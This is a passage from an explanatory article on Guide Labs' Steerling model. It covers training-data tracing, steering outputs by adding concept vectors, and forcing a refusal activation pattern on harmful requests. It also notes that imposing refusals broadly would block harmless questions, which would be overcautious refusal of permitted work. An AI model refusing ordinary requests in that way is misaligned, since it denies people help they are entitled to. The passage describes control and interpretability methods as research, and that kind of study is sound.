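Guide Labs also searches the training data for passages similar to an output. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes this as tracing outputs to the documents that shaped them. In one of its examples, the search for "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" returned passages about Abraham Lincoln. The subject is related, but the model can't have learned about Obama from those passages.

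The later paper makes the more careful claim that the search shows similarity, not cause. To establish cause, researchers would have to estimate what the model would have written without a particular document, which is impractical with 11 billion passages. The similarity is also indirect, because a different model produced the numbers that represent the stored passages, so another small network has to translate Steerling's representation before the search can begin. The results may help someone find a likely source or spot copied text, but they don't explain why the model wrote a sentence.

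### Changing an output through its concepts

A concept that people can read should also be useful for correcting the model. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's list of numbers to the network's earlier layers and having a language model rate the resulting text. The rater gave one score from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and another for the quality of the writing.

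| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding the concept, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, adding a concept made it appear more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but the writing was noticeably worse. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly they were added. The researchers concluded that the model had never learned to respond to such changes, so they trained it to. Its combined score then roughly matched the earlier version's score when the concept was described in the prompt.

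Guide Labs also used a more forceful method for harmful requests, recording the pattern of activations behind the reply "I cannot help with that" and imposing it when the model received requests about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Together with suppressing harmful concepts, this reduced the rate of harmful replies from 80% to 29%. Training a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrected examples worked less well, but the difference may be partly due to the model rather than the method.

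Imposing a refusal is useful only if someone can tell which requests are harmful. Imposing it on every request would also block harmless questions, so the number of unnecessary refusals matters as much as the reduction in harmful replies. A rate of 29% would be far too high for a mental health chatbot.

### What outsiders can test

All the measurements of Steerling described here come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the model. Outsiders can check some of them because the company has published the model's weights and the code to run it. For example, they could remove the unnamed concepts and see how much performance drops, or look for leakage by testing whether the activation of "sports" predicts a person's gender in texts that are otherwise similar.

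Other claims are harder to check. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the description of the software package, the package includes neither the training code nor direct support for searching the training data. Anyone repeating the scaling experiments would therefore have to rebuild much of the system from the paper. The company provides the weights for research and evaluation. It asks anyone interested in commercial use to get in touch because it is still reviewing the licences of its training data, so a hospital or court can't assume that it may use the weights.

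Anyone considering Steerling for high-stakes work would also need to know whether seeing the concepts helps people catch more of its errors. The human study tested only the concepts' names. A 100-token reply could have up to 16,000 separate concept contributions, 12,800 of them from unnamed concepts. Guide Labs makes this manageable by summing each concept's contributions over a passage and ranking the totals. A reviewer would then see a short list of plausible topics, much like the displays that data scientists accepted too readily in the experiments with planted errors.
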